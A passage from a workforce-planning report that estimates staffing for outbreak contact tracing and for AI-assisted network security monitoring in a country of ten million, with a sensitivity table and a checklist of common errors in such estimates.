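At 1,000 cases a day, limiting each investigator to 30 cases a month would take about 1,000 investigators, leaving 2,000 of the 3,000 FTEs to call contacts. At 4,300 cases a day, each investigator would have about 130 cases a month. Busy departments may have differed from quiet ones in other ways, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but they fit the Johns Hopkins threshold fairly well.

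The 281 figure is for a much larger epidemic, with about 6,100 cases a day in a country of this size. If cases started at 100 a day and doubled every week, they would pass 1,000 in a little over three weeks and 6,100 in about six. San Francisco took eight weeks to expand its tracing staff from 19 to 118. Even with unlimited money, the country could not recruit 28,100 FTEs in time.

A better plan would be to have about 3,000 tracers and decide beforehand what to do when they can't keep up. When cases reach 500 a day, a week before the threshold at this growth rate, tracers could start prioritising hospitals, care homes and people at high risk. The government could use that week to prepare limits on gatherings and other measures to reduce contact. In *Operational Considerations for Adapting a Contact Tracing Program*, the CDC also expects programmes to set priorities once they have hundreds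 or thousands of new cases a day.

The government should keep the tracers after it introduces restrictions. If the restrictions work, cases will fall to a level at which tracing can help again. If the government laid tracers off at the peak, it would have to recruit and train replacements a few months later.

### Network monitoring

The cyber estimate starts from the 1,020 FTEs needed to staff 50 shared security operations centres. It assumes that a country of ten million has 1,000 operators of essential services, which a government could check against its own lists. If the work triples and AI multiplies each person's output by 1.92, the need becomes:

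1,020 × 3 ÷ 1.92 = about 1,590 FTEs

Without AI, the same work would take about 3,060 staff. If AI multiplied each worker's output by 1.3, which is closer to the evidence so far, it would take about 2,350.

The formula keeps the same proportion of spare time for busy days. With AI's help, handling three times the original number of alerts would take each centre about 62 hours of work a day. Its four seats provide 96 hours, so they could still cope on an average day. A government could therefore stay at 1,020 FTEs if it accepted longer delays on busy days. This would be risky, because a flaw in widely used software could send alerts to every centre at once.

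Staffing 50 centres around the clock still takes at least about 255 FTEs, and AI can't lower that minimum just by helping people work faster. An analyst who finishes the night's alerts in one hour instead of six still has to stay until morning in case another arrives.

AI still saves many posts if operators share centres, because 1,590 is well above the minimum, but it would save none if all 1,000 operators kept separate centres. Each operator's two hours of alerts a day would rise to six if the work tripled, or to about three if AI helped with the tripled work. One seat could handle any of these workloads, so the country would need about 5,090 FTEs in every case.

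The 1,590 FTEs cover monitoring only. Patching and incident response required about 540 more in the earlier example, before any growth in workload.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time and ranks the inputs by how much the result moves. All figures are FTEs.

| Input | Range | Result | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the outbreak | 30 to 281 tracers per 100,000 | 3,000 to 28,100 | 25,100 |
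| Hours per case, at 1,000 cases a day | 6 to 25 | 1,270 to 5,300 | 4,030 |
| Network monitoring | Shared or separate centres | 1,590 or 5,090 | 3,500 |
| Public health hires, at 15% attrition | 400 to 1,200 a year | 2,960 to 5,020 after three years | 2,060 |
| AI multiplier | 3.6 to 1.3 | 850 to 2,350 | 1,500 |
| Public health attrition | 25% to 10% | 3,170 to 4,460 after three years | 1,290 |
| Growth in cyber work | 1.5 to 3 times | 790 to 1,590 | 800 |
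| Spare time at shared centres | Four seats, or the original proportion | 1,020 or 1,590 | 570 |
| Growth needed in state health departments | Half or all of the estimate | 5,180 to 5,580 | 400 |
| Productive hours for analysts | 36 to 29 a week | 1,460 to 1,810 | 350 |

The order in the table depends partly on the ranges, which are judgements, and partly on how far ahead the planner looks. Over three years, attrition changes the result by about 1,290 FTEs. In the steady state, the difference between 10% and 25% attrition is 4,800 FTEs, which would put attrition second. A government planning for the next decade should worry about retention much more than the table suggests.

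Several of the largest differences come from decisions rather than missing facts. The government can choose the outbreak it staffs for, whether operators share centres and how many people it hires. More research can show what each choice costs, but it won't determine which one to make.

Hours per case is probably the most useful input to measure. A few health departments could log their time on the next 100 cases of measles or food poisoning, at almost no cost. The hours for a new disease would differ, but local figures would be a better starting point than a range of 6 to 25 hours. For cyber work, a few centres could record how many alerts each analyst finishes in a week with and without AI.

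### Signs that an estimate has gone wrong

Some mistakes can make a plan look much stronger than it is. Most are easy to find if someone looks for them:

- The plan reports a gap but no funded posts. This country's public health gap is 2,440 FTEs. If the budget pays for only 1,000 more, training 2,440 people will leave many of them looking for other work. The plan should show the number of funded posts next to the gap, with the date when any grant runs out.
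- It counts people who finished a course as staff. San Francisco trained 338 people in 2020, according to Martin and colleagues, but its tracing workforce amounted to 108 FTEs. At that rate, 3,000 course completions would give this country about 960 FTEs. The payroll or shift rota is a better source than the training records.
- It counts reservists twice. Suppose 500 of the 3,000 tracers are health department staff who would leave their usual work. Adding 3,000 to the 5,580 permanent posts gives 8,580, but only 8,080 people's work is available. A list with one entry per person, showing where each would work in an emergency, would catch this.
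- It applies an AI gain from a single task to the whole job. In the earlier example, investigating alerts 2.6 times as fast gave a multiplier of only about 1.4. Using 2.6 would give a need of about 1,170 monitoring staff when the country needs about 2,100. The people who ran the trial can usually say which tasks it left out.
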